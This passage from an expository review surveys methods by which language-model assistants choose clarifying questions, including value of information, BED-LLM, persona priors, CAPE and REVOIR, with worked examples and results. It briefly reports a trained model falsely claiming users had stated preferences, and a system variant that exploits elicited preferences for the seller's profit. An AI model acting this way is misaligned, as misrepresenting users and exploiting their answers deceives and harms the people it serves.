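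They tested the method on a decision about prenatal testing, using the recorded preferences of 51 pregnant women. The program asked whether a woman would prefer a certain outcome or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and chose each question by its value. It learned its prior from four fifths of the women and replayed the answers of the rest. With a looser stopping threshold, it asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter one, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. Both thresholds required few questions for a problem with 108 possible outcomes. Some losses were much larger than the average, however, reaching 0.28 under the looser threshold.

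An entropy threshold, which stops the questions once the assistant's uncertainty falls below a set number of bits, works much less well in the Lisbon example. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the assistant asks about breakfast even after a truthful answer about the area, because at least 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain, all about breakfast. Raising the threshold to 1 bit makes things worse if the assistant also chooses questions by information gain. It then asks about breakfast first, its uncertainty drops below 1 bit whatever the answer, and it books a hotel without asking about the area.

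### Why free information cannot lower the expected score

Leaving aside the time and effort of asking, a question's value can be zero but never negative. To see why, let *p* be the probability that the user wants to be near the venue. Booking there scores *p* on average, and booking in the old town scores 1 − *p*, so each score is a straight line when plotted against *p*. The assistant chooses the option with the higher average score, and that higher score forms a V with its lowest point at *p* = 0.5.

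An answer moves *p* up or down, but the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each answer is, always equals the prior. An answer about breakfast moves *p* from 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.6. Both points lie on the right arm of the V, so their average height is still 0.7. A 90% reliable answer about the area moves *p* to 0.95 or 0.21, which lie on opposite arms. The heights there are 0.95 and 0.79, and their weighted average is 0.90.

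The same argument works for any number of actions and goals. The maximum of several linear functions is always *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never passes below it. The average score after an answer therefore can't be lower than the score before asking. It is higher only if some answer would change the assistant's action.

The proof by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues requires that the question change only the assistant's belief. The same actions must be available afterwards, and each must score the same as before for a given goal. If the last room near the venue sells out while the user is thinking, the question has lowered the score. The user's goal must also stay fixed, which rules out questions that lead users to change what they want.

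The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people answer. Suppose it would be right 70% of the time without asking. If it believes that answers are 90% reliable when they are really 60% reliable, it will follow every answer and be right only 60% of the time. Asking then makes it less accurate, even if the question takes the user no time or effort.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they have no fixed list of actions. A model writes new drafts after each answer, and the new drafts may happen to be worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking still helps if the gain it makes possible exceeds

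ε + (D − ε)δᴷ,

where D is the width of the range of scores, K is the number of drafts, and δ is the largest chance that a draft falls more than ε short of the best possible one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.2. With one draft the sum is 0.24, so a question worth 0.2 has no guarantee of helping. With two drafts the sum is 0.09, and the guarantee holds.

### Where looking one question ahead fails

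Under the stopping rule above, the assistant judges each question only by the benefit of its own answer and ignores later questions that answer may make useful. This *one-step lookahead* can make the assistant stop too soon.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to arrange a meeting between two colleagues, Ana and Ben. Each will be in either Lisbon or Porto that day, with equal probability and independently of the other. They should meet in person if they are in the same city and by video otherwise. The right choice scores 1 and the wrong one 0, so guessing scores 0.5 on average.

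If the assistant learns only that Ana will be in Lisbon, Ben is still equally likely to be in either city, so the score stays at 0.5. The same is true if it learns only where Ben will be. Each question is worth 0 on its own, so an assistant that looks only one step ahead asks nothing. Together, the two answers raise the score to 1, a gain of 0.5. Information gain gives each question one bit and would lead the assistant to ask both. But it would also give one bit to any other yes/no question with equally likely answers, such as whether Ana takes milk in her coffee, so choosing the right questions this way is partly luck.

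The problem also arises in the hotel example. A 70% reliable answer about the area is worth 0 on its own, but the answer "old town", which comes up 42% of the time, leaves the assistant undecided. A second independent answer is then worth 0.2. The plan of asking again only after "old town" is therefore worth 0.42 × 0.2, or about 0.08. It takes 1.42 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if each question subtracts less than about 0.06 from that value.

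Boutilier constructed a case in which six outcomes lie in a circle. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes and dislikes the other four, but the assistant doesn't know which two the user loves. A loved outcome is worth about 0.95 and a disliked one about 0.05. For each neighbouring pair, there is a decision that produces one of the two at random. A seventh decision always produces a safe outcome, worth about 0.75.

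Suppose the assistant learns that the user loves one particular outcome, which leaves two possible pairs. Betting on one of them scores 0.95 if it is right and 0.50 if it is wrong, or 0.725 on average, which is just below the safe outcome's score. A "no" leaves four pairs and makes any bet even worse. No single answer changes the decision, so one-step lookahead chooses the safe outcome without asking anything. But two or three truthful answers would identify the pair and raise the score to 0.95, and in Boutilier's example each question lowered the score by only 0.02.

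### Planning several questions

Boutilier's remedy is to treat the conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model for making a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters. The hidden state is what the user wants, which stays the same throughout. At each step the assistant either asks a question, which has a cost and changes its belief, or makes a decision, which ends the process. The value of a belief, V(b), is the best score the assistant can expect from that point on:

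V(b) = the larger of max E[U(d, g)] and max [Σ P(a) V(bₐ) − c(q)].

The first maximum is over decisions and the second is over questions. (Boutilier also discounts later rewards slightly.) Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the value of a question includes the value of every question that might follow it.

In the Ana and Ben example, the assistant can work backwards from the second question. Suppose each question lowers the score by 0.05. Once the assistant knows where Ana is, it scores 0.5 by guessing and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 by asking about Ben. Before it knows anything, asking about Ana therefore leads to a score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so it asks both questions.

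The computation needed for this kind of planning grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten possible yes/no questions, looking one step ahead means considering 20 combinations of question and answer, and looking three steps ahead raises that to 5,760 sequences. Chajewska and colleagues called full lookahead intractable and judged each question by its own answer alone. REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method for language models, also looks only one step ahead.

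Boutilier did most of the computing before the conversation by approximating the value of many possible beliefs. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main calculation took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. Choosing an action then took a few hundredths of a second. But the approximations were loose, and the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. The approximations also depended on a fixed set of question types, whereas a language model can write any question.

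### Measuring information about the decision

A middle course is to measure information gain only for the thing the assistant needs to predict. Rainforth and colleagues point out that expected information gain can apply to almost any quantity of interest, including later predictions. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, likewise set Lindley's information about a model's parameter beside information about a prediction. If *z* is the quantity the assistant needs to predict, this *prediction-focused information gain* is

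H(z) − Σ P(a) H(z | a).

In the Lisbon example, *z* is the area the user wants. A truthful answer about the area still provides 0.88 bits, but the information from an answer about breakfast drops from 1 bit to 0.03. It is not zero because people who want breakfast are somewhat more likely to prefer the venue. A 70% reliable answer about the area still provides 0.10 bits although its one-step value is zero, which is useful if a second answer could build on it.

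The assistant has to know which predictions matter for the task, but it doesn't need a score for every mistake. This makes the measure easier to use than value of information, but like entropy, it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. If there is a 5% chance that the user needs a room without stairs, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, although getting that wrong could ruin the stay.

The measure also fails for Ana and Ben. If *z* is whether they should meet in person, the uncertainty about *z* starts at one bit and stays there after an answer to either question alone. Both questions therefore score zero, as they do under one-step value of information.

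### When one question at a time is good enough

An assistant follows a *greedy* strategy if it chooses the question with the highest expected benefit at each step, without planning ahead. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) identifies a condition under which this works well. A measure of progress is *adaptively submodular* if the expected benefit of a question never rises as other answers come in, which is a form of diminishing returns. If Δ(q | A) is the expected benefit of asking question q given the answers A, then Δ(q | A) ≥ Δ(q | B) whenever B contains all the answers in A.

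If further answers also never reduce the measure, the greedy strategy achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best possible plan achieves with the same number of questions. Golovin and Krause show that without diminishing returns, under standard assumptions about computing, no efficient method can guarantee a result anywhere near the best for every problem. Value of information does not always have diminishing returns. For Ana and Ben, the benefit of the question about Ben rises from 0 to 0.5 once the assistant knows where Ana is.

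Greedy information gain does have a guarantee if the assistant needs to identify the exact goal and answers are truthful. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, report that this method needs on average at most ln(1/*p*) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where *p* is the probability of the least likely goal. For the four Lisbon goals that factor is 3.3, but the greedy method actually averages 2 questions and the best plan 1.9.

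The guarantee no longer holds if the assistant only needs to know which action to take. Suppose there are 20 equally likely goals, 19 of them call for the same action, and each question asks whether one particular goal is the right one. All the questions are equally informative about the exact goal, so a greedy assistant may ask about ten before it finds the answer. Asking about the one goal that calls for a different action would have been enough. Choosing questions by how informative they are about the action solves this case, but Golovin and colleagues prove that this method can also lead the assistant to ask far too many questions when they are useful only in combination.

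They propose a measure that avoids both problems. It links every two goals that call for different actions and gives each link a weight equal to the product of the two goals' probabilities. An answer cuts a link when it rules out at least one of the two goals. The assistant picks the question that it expects to cut the most weight, and stops when no links remain.

For Ana and Ben there are four possible combinations of cities and four links of equal weight. Learning where Ana is cuts three of the links, and then learning where Ben is cuts the last. The first question now has value for its contribution to the pair, and the returns diminish as the theory requires. Golovin and colleagues prove that, on average, the method needs at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan.

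In the Lisbon example, the links have a total weight of 0.21. The area question cuts all of it, so the assistant asks about the area and stops. The breakfast question would still cut 0.16 on average, because any answer rules out some goals, even though no answer could change the booking. The measure is therefore good for choosing the order of questions but can't show whether a question is worth asking. It also works less well when answers are unreliable, because even asking every question may not cut every link, as *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) explains.

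### One payoff for user and assistant

The calculations so far treat the user as a source of answers. In an *assistance game*, the user and the assistant are both players and share a single payoff, but only the user knows the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the framework in 2016, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted it to conversation. The user begins with a request, and the two take turns. Their joint payoff is the score of the final outcome minus the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and dealing with wrong actions, so the burden of a question counts equally against both players.

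If the assistant assumes the user behaves in a fixed pattern, the game becomes a POMDP like Boutilier's, except that the user can also make corrections. Suppose the Lisbon room is refundable, booking the wrong room and correcting it lowers the score by 0.1, and the user catches every mistake. Booking near the venue at once scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Asking first scores 0.95, assuming the user answers truthfully and the question lowers the score by 0.05, so the assistant should book. If the user catches only half the mistakes, booking at once scores 0.84 and the assistant should ask, so it has to estimate how attentive the user is.

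The theory also assumes that the assistant shares the user's payoff, but a company that earns commission on bookings may not build its assistant that way. Boutilier describes a variation in which the system uses what it learns about the user to increase its own profit, and another in which users try to hide their preferences to prevent this. An assistant that shares the user's payoff can use the answer to "What is the most you would pay?" to rule out hotels, while a seller could use it to set the price.

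## Experiments with simulated users: choosing the next question

In the Lisbon example, the goals, the questions and the reliability of the answers were known from the start. An assistant working on a real request has to find or estimate them, and since about 2023 researchers have tried to get them from the language model. They test their methods mostly on simulated users.

### What the language model supplies

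To score questions by expected information gain, an assistant needs a list of goals the user might have, a list of questions it could ask, and the probability of each answer under each goal. It also needs a way to update its belief about the user's goal after each reply.

A language model can write lists of goals and questions when prompted. It generates text by giving a probability to every possible next word, so if the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", researchers can see the probability of each. Predicting the answer for each pair of goal and question takes 225 predictions per turn with 15 goals and 15 questions.

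Models' guesses sometimes lack variety or contradict earlier answers. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) asked a model 200 times for a famous person who fitted the answers so far, and it mostly named the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. In another conversation, GPT-4o-mini proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks even though an earlier answer had established that the person was male.

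It also matters whether the model starts from a goal and predicts the answer, or starts from an answer and infers the goal. In probability theory both orders give the same joint probabilities, but with language models they usually don't. Choudhury and colleagues start from the goal, because uncertainty about a "yes" or "no" is easier to measure than uncertainty over all the texts that could describe a goal. When they reversed the order in a guessing game about animals, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 93% to 70%.

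### Splitting the possibilities evenly

The early methods chose questions to narrow down a fixed list of possibilities. In *Active Preference Inference Using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis had a language model judge which items on the list fitted each possible answer, then asked the question expected to leave the least entropy. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) also chose questions to reduce entropy over a fixed set of possibilities. Both methods assume that each goal allows only one answer to a given question, so the information gained equals the entropy of the answer, and the best yes/no question splits the remaining possibilities in half.

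In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) did not use the fixed list. In their method, the model writes several different solutions to the user's request and several candidate questions. The method then works out which answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly.

One of their examples is the request "Write a function to search for an item in a list." The model might write four programs that all do this:

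| Program | If the item is in the list | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A | returns "true" | returns "false" |
| B | returns its position | returns nothing |
| C | returns its position | stops with an error |
| D | returns every position where it occurs | returns an empty list |

Suppose the four programs are equally likely. Asking whether the function should return a position or a true/false value separates A from the rest and gains 0.81 bits. Asking what should happen when the item is missing gains the full 2 bits, because each program does something different.

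A question with more possible answers can provide more information, up to log *n* bits for *n* answers. At the extreme, the assistant could show the user every program and ask which one they want. The user would then have to examine them all, so Kobalczyk and colleagues favour questions with few answers. Their formula also subtracts the expected cost of getting an answer.

They treat all the solutions as equally likely because the model's probabilities may not match what this user wants. They also assume that users answer truthfully. They acknowledge that people sometimes answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but treat this as random noise and don't model it. The question about missing items therefore scores 2 bits even if the user has never thought about them.

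### One turn of BED-LLM

BED-LLM allows for uncertain answers. Its main test is the game of 20 Questions, in which one player thinks of a person, animal or thing and the other tries to identify it with at most 20 yes/no questions. Language models play both roles.

Suppose the questioner has learned that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. The next turn has four steps:

1. The model lists varied people who might fit, aiming for at least 15, and the program removes any who contradict an earlier answer. Those left get equal probabilities.
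2. The model proposes about 15 questions that would divide the list.
3. For each question and each person, the model predicts the answer, and the program calculates the expected information gain.
4. The questioner asks the question with the highest gain, records the answer, and keeps the people who still fit for the next turn.

The calculation in step 3 uses the formula

EIG(q) ≈ H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pₙ).

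Here *N* is the number of people on the list, pₙ is the set of predicted answer probabilities if the *n*th person is the right one, and p̄ is the average of pₙ over the list. The first term is the entropy of the answer now, and the second is the average entropy it would have if the right person were known.

Take five names: Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy and Elvis Presley. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.975 for Laurie and Banksy when the question is "Is this person European?", and 0.025 for the other three. The average probability of "yes" is 0.405, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.17 bits, so the question gains about 0.80. These figures match an illustration by Choudhury and colleagues, who compare several questions:

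| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the person were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

A method that scored questions only by the entropy of their answers would rate the question about metal almost as highly as the one about Europe. But the model could hardly predict this person's taste in metal even if it were told who he was, so his answer would do almost nothing to help identify him.

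BED-LLM checks each person against the earlier answers and removes anyone for whom the model gives any of those answers a probability below 0.2. This takes less computation than a full update by Bayes' rule, but it is harsher. In the Lisbon example, a user who wants to be near the venue says "old town" by mistake 10% of the time. After that answer, Bayes' rule still gives the venue a probability of 0.21, but BED-LLM's filter would remove both venue goals because 0.1 is below the threshold. One mistaken answer could therefore rule out the user's true goal for the rest of the conversation.

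### How well it guesses

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM with six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 assorted things. The questioner knew the category but never saw the list of targets. On average, BED-LLM's success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than that of the same model simply told to ask good questions. They also changed one part of the method at a time. With GPT-4o, the percentages of targets identified were:

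| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply told to ask | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Model told to reason before asking | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split of the list | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM, but choosing by entropy of the answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks from the candidate questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

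Most of these figures have a standard error of four or five points, so the 93 and 88 for animals may not really differ. But removing the filter clearly lowered success, by 34 to 68 points, compared with 5 to 22 for choosing questions by entropy alone. Part of the loss from removing the filter probably comes from the guesses, since the questioner uses the same belief to guess and to choose questions. Still, an accurate list of possibilities seems to matter more here than the exact formula for scoring questions.

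The extra computation takes time. With another model, Qwen2.5-72B, the full set of animal games took about two and a half hours with BED-LLM and 26 minutes with simple prompting. The list of possibilities can be fairly short, though. In one game, the ranking of five candidate questions was the same with ten people on the list as with 85.

Taste in films is vaguer than a hidden animal's properties, which mostly have clear yes/no answers. In a test on films, Choudhury and colleagues turned 200 real people's film ratings into written profiles and had a language model answer questions as each person would. The assistant asked five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option, and recommended ten films after each answer. The model playing the user scored each film from 1 to 5.

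BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from simple prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in the guessing games. Choosing questions by the entropy of the answer did not improve on simple prompting.

### Starting from what other people are like

BED-LLM has to build its list of possibilities during the conversation, but an assistant can also prepare a belief in advance from profiles of people. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) used 2,058 such profiles, called *personas*, each based on a real American who had answered more than 500 questions about themselves. GPT-5-mini estimated how likely each persona was to give each possible answer to a new question.

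The method treats a new user as if they were one of these personas and gives each persona a probability of being the right one. After each answer, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The update is exact and takes little computing because the list of personas is finite. To predict the answer to another question, the method averages the personas' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

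Suppose there are two personas, equally likely at first. The first would call religion "very important" with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.1. If the user says it is very important, the probability of the first persona rises from 0.5 to 0.875. If the first persona would agree with a later statement 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the predicted chance that the user agrees rises from 0.55 to 0.74. Unlike BED-LLM's filter, the update keeps the second persona on the list, so later answers can make it more probable again.

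Wang and colleagues tested the method on WorldValuesBench, a collection of real survey answers about subjects such as family, religion and politics. They kept 91 questions with four answer options each, chose five at random as targets, and let the program ask some of the other 86 before predicting the targets. They used about 70,000 people's answers to adjust the starting probabilities of the personas and tested the predictions on another 17,692 people. Because the program looked up answers that people had already given, this test is more realistic than one in which a language model plays the user.

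They measured accuracy by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the person's actual answer. A lower score is better, and giving all four options equal probability scores 1.386. The fixed set in the table is one list of questions that the program chose in advance for everyone. The last column shows whichever of several adaptive tests, of the kind examiners use, was most accurate with 20 questions or fewer.

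| Questions asked | Personas, adaptive | Personas, fixed set | Personas, random | Conventional adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.019 | 1.039 | 1.033 | 1.044 |
| 10 | 1.006 | 1.020 | 1.022 | 1.033 |
| 15 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.015 | 1.022 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.010 | 1.015 |
| 86 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.006 |

Adaptive questions gave the best predictions after five and ten questions, but the lead was small. Their log loss of 1.019 corresponds to a typical probability of 36.1% for the right answer, compared with 35.6% for random questions. After 15 questions, the fixed set was ahead, and after 20, its answers gave better predictions than the answers to all 86 questions.

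Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because no persona fits a real person exactly. The adaptive method settles too early on a slightly wrong group of personas, then chooses questions that narrow down that group further. The fixed set covers a wider range of topics and doesn't depend on the early answers.

They also tried simulated people, whose answers they drew from the personas, so the belief was correct by construction. Adaptive questions then stayed ahead at every length short of the full 86 questions. A test with simulated users can therefore hide a weakness that shows up with real answers.

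The personas' predictions also need to express uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues gave each persona one expected answer with a 10% chance of something else, the log loss rose above 1.3 after a moderate number of questions, almost as bad as spreading the probability evenly. With predictions that confident, a few answers can push the probability of the wrong persona close to 1, and later answers can hardly correct it.

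Unlike a conventional adaptive test, the persona method can use a question that nobody has answered before, because a language model predicts the answers. But GPT-5-mini has to be given the questions in advance, so it would need to make 2,058 predictions for every question an assistant invents during a conversation.

### Fifteen criteria and five questions

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to how an assistant explains things. Its system, CAPE, assumes the task is clear but people want different kinds of answers. A physical therapist who asks about lower back pain may want anatomical detail, while a patient may want simple instructions.

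The experiments used problems in medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense, with 100 problems in each area and 50 simulated users for each problem. CAPE considers 15 criteria for each problem, such as a conversational tone, formal definitions or real-world examples. Each user cares about only two to four of them, and CAPE can ask about only five. If a user cares about three of the 15, asking about five at random will reveal only one of the three on average, so the assistant has to infer most of the rest.

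CAPE predicts a user's preferences with a simple statistical model trained on complete profiles of other simulated users. For each criterion, the model learns a weighted sum that predicts the user's preference from their answers about the other criteria. It has about 12,000 adjustable numbers, while the language models that Bose and colleagues used for comparison have 8 billion.

In one example, an assistant has to explain why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks each of two users whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who strongly wants it about humour, and the user who strongly rejects it about formal definitions, because people in the training profiles who dislike a casual tone tend to want formality. It finds all three of each user's preferences within five questions.

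After the questions, CAPE predicts the user's preferences on all 15 criteria and passes them to GPT-4.1, which writes the explanation. GPT-4.1 also judges how well the explanation fits the user's true profile. On the scale in the table, 0 is the score of an explanation written without any knowledge of the user, and 100 is the score of one written with the full profile:

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
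|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask five questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Assuming that everyone has average preferences scores 72 to 82 without asking any questions. CAPE's five questions add only four to six points. The prompted language model asks five questions and scores far lower than the average-preference method, because it has no data on what other people want and uses only the preferences the user has stated.

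Bose and colleagues then tested what produced CAPE's improvement over the average. When they removed the links between preferences, so that the system could not infer anything about formality from an answer about tone, the score hardly rose above the average however many questions the system asked. With the links in place, even random questions closed 21% of the gap between the average and full knowledge. Adaptive questions closed 24%, about as much as six random ones, so choosing questions adaptively saved one question per user.

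The researchers compared four adaptive rules, including information gain. In each set of problems, the best rule beat random selection by only 0.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, no more than the usual variation between trials. They selected information gain for only one of the four sets.

In this setting, most of the benefit comes from knowing which preferences tend to occur together, and much less comes from choosing the next question. That choice might matter more with a wider range of questions. CAPE picks from 15 criteria that Bose and colleagues had already filtered for relevance to the problem, so even a question picked at random was sensible. In the guessing games, by contrast, an assistant could waste a turn by asking whether someone born in the 20th century was born in the 19th.

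CAPE also learned these links from simulated people. If real people who dislike a casual tone don't especially want formal definitions, its inferences will be less accurate. Collecting complete profiles from real people would require asking each person about many criteria, but only once, while building the system.

### Doing the work in training

BED-LLM makes its calculations while the user waits. A developer can instead train a language model to ask good questions directly, which takes more work beforehand but adds little time to the conversation. In an early example, *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations where its questions had led to good results.

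Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, made training examples by deleting facts one by one from user profiles. They borrowed the idea from image generators that learn by adding noise to pictures and then removing it. A language model first arranges the facts in a person's film profile from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The method then deletes the facts, starting with the most specific.

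In one profile, the first fact removed is the person's limited interest in animated musical dramas, and the last is a liking for action, adventure, fantasy and comedy. The model trains on these steps in reverse, learning to ask the question that would restore the next fact to a partly empty profile. It therefore learns to ask *funnel questions*, which start with broad subjects such as genre and move on to details such as directors or humour.

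Montazeralghaem and colleagues let the trained model ask a simulated user up to ten questions, then compared the profile it built with the true one using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how many words and phrases two texts share. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The questions recovered more of the profile, but the scores don't measure whether the user would get better recommendations. Training also teaches the model to ask general questions before specific ones, but doesn't account for which answers would change the recommendation.

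Reinforcement learning needs no example questions. The model tries different questions, and training makes those that lead to a high score more likely. Bose and colleagues trained the comparison model for CAPE this way, giving it a single score at the end of each conversation for how well the explanation fitted the user. The model ended up asking almost everyone the same questions. In one medical problem, eight users had entirely different preferences, but the model asked them all about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, in that order.

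A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of the five questions helped. With 15 criteria, there are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions, and the best sequence depends on the user. A fixed list that suits the average user earns a fair score in most conversations, so the model can learn it easily. To learn when to depart from the list, it would have to try many alternatives with many kinds of user. The statistical model behind CAPE has an easier task, because it trains on each user's preference for each criterion separately.

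Bose and colleagues measured this by having two users answer the same question differently and checking whether the next question differed. With CAPE, it differed in 39% to 62% of cases, depending on the set of problems. With the reinforcement-learning model, it differed in 0% to 28%. The 0% result was in mathematics, where that model nevertheless got its best score.

However, changing questions often does not guarantee a good result. CollabLLM, a model trained for general conversation, changed its next question in 28% to 44% of cases but scored only 20 to 26 on the scale from 0 to 100. It mostly moved between general subjects, such as the user's background and how they like to learn.

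Simulating the rest of the conversation is one way to judge a question by what it leads to. Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judging each possible reply by its outcomes in later turns.

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) rewarded individual questions for their information gain. Their method, ASIG, calculates the gain almost exactly as BED-LLM does, but only during training. *Amortising* means doing this heavy computation once, in advance, so that the finished model can ask questions without it. The model also got 5 points for a correct guess and lost 1 point for any other question. For the first half of training, it received only these points, because at first it rarely made a specific guess.

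Hartmann and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on 20 Questions, using 1,000 targets from categories such as fruit, cities and sports. They then tested the models on animals and plants, which were not among the training categories. The table gives the percentage of targets identified:

| Model and category | Before training | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
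| 7 billion parameters, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion parameters, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14 billion parameters, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

In one game the target was a honey bee. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model found out that the animal was no larger than a car, but later asked whether it was a type of elephant, rhinoceros or hippopotamus, and ran out of questions. After training, it found out that the animal was cold-blooded, had wings and was an insect, and named the bee on the eleventh question.

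ASIG was 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM, but more accurate in only two of the four tests. BED-LLM also scored far lower in these tests than in those of Choudhury and colleagues, where an 8-billion-parameter model identified 63% of the animals. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Choudhury and colleagues asked the model for its best guess after each turn, whereas Hartmann and colleagues counted only games in which the model named the target as one of its 20 questions. Hartmann and colleagues also used different language models and their own version of the BED-LLM program. But in the same test, the larger model identified fewer animals with BED-LLM than without it, so the method does not help every model.

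To see whether the skill carried over to other tasks, Hartmann and colleagues had the trained models question a simulated patient before answering a medical question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.1% to 54.2%, and it committed to a wrong answer more often, in 22.2% of cases, up from 20.7%. Training on a guessing game seems to help little with medical questions.

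ASIG's results suggest that reinforcement learning with a reward for each question can improve questioning. They don't prove that this reward caused the improvement, because Hartmann and colleagues have not yet separated its effect from that of the points for correct guesses. A closer comparison with CAPE would keep CAPE's statistical model and use reinforcement learning only to choose the questions, with a reward after each one. Bose and colleagues propose this experiment but have not run it.

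### How the simulated users answer

The instructions for the simulated users in the CAPE tests include a list of preferences. If the assistant asks about something on the list, the user gives a short, direct answer that agrees with it. If asked about something unrelated, the user reports having no strong preference and must not invent one. The answers therefore reveal only existing preferences, and none of the tests with simulated users shows what happens when a question leads someone to form a preference. Bose and colleagues say that CAPE does not try to help users form preferences they have not yet considered, and that real users' answers may be noisy or inconsistent, or may change.

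Simulated users can also be too agreeable. In a separate experiment, Bose and colleagues trained a model with simulated users who added a sentence or two to each answer. The model began its questions with statements such as "You mentioned you prefer auditory repetition", although the user had not said so. The simulated user never objected, as a real person might well have, so the training didn't discourage the false claims.

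Changing the simulated user can change the score even when the assistant stays the same. Montazeralghaem and colleagues compared two simulated users, a general-purpose language model and a smaller one they had trained for the role. Every questioner scored lower with the general-purpose model, which sometimes failed to find answers that were in the profile. The questions looked more effective with the trained model only because it was better at finding those answers.

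Choudhury and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using different language models for the questioner and the simulated user, and BED-LLM kept its advantage. But two language models may still resemble each other more than either resembles a person. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, for example, people left out important facts far more often than the simulated user did.

Most of these experiments also fix the number of questions in advance and don't lower the final score for asking them. CAPE asks five questions even if the user has no strong preference about the first four. REVOIR, by contrast, weighs each question against its burden on the user before asking it.

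## Experiments with simulated users: when to stop and when not to ask

Before every message, REVOIR decides whether to ask a question or act. It estimates how well the task would turn out either way, subtracts the burden on the user, and picks the option with the higher score. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users to test it on ambiguous factual questions and household tasks.

### One turn of REVOIR

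One of the ambiguous questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", a story that has been filmed several times. A turn has four steps:

1. The language model lists up to five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or the 1973 television film. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each guess fits the conversation, and the program turns the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
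2. The model writes an answer based on those weights and rates it against each guess. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. The model writes five candidate questions. For each question and each guess, it plays a user who means that version and writes the reply. It then updates the weights, writes a new answer and rates that answer. The weighted average of these ratings is the value of the question.
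4. The program subtracts the burden of the messages. It asks the best question only if that question's value is still higher than the value of acting.

Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an answer scores 1 if it names the right actor and 0 otherwise. Naming the 1947 actor scores 0.6 on average. Asking "Which version?" first raises the score to 1, so REVOIR asks unless the burden is 0.4 or more. If the user had written "the original film", the first weight might be 0.98, and the same question would add only 0.02.

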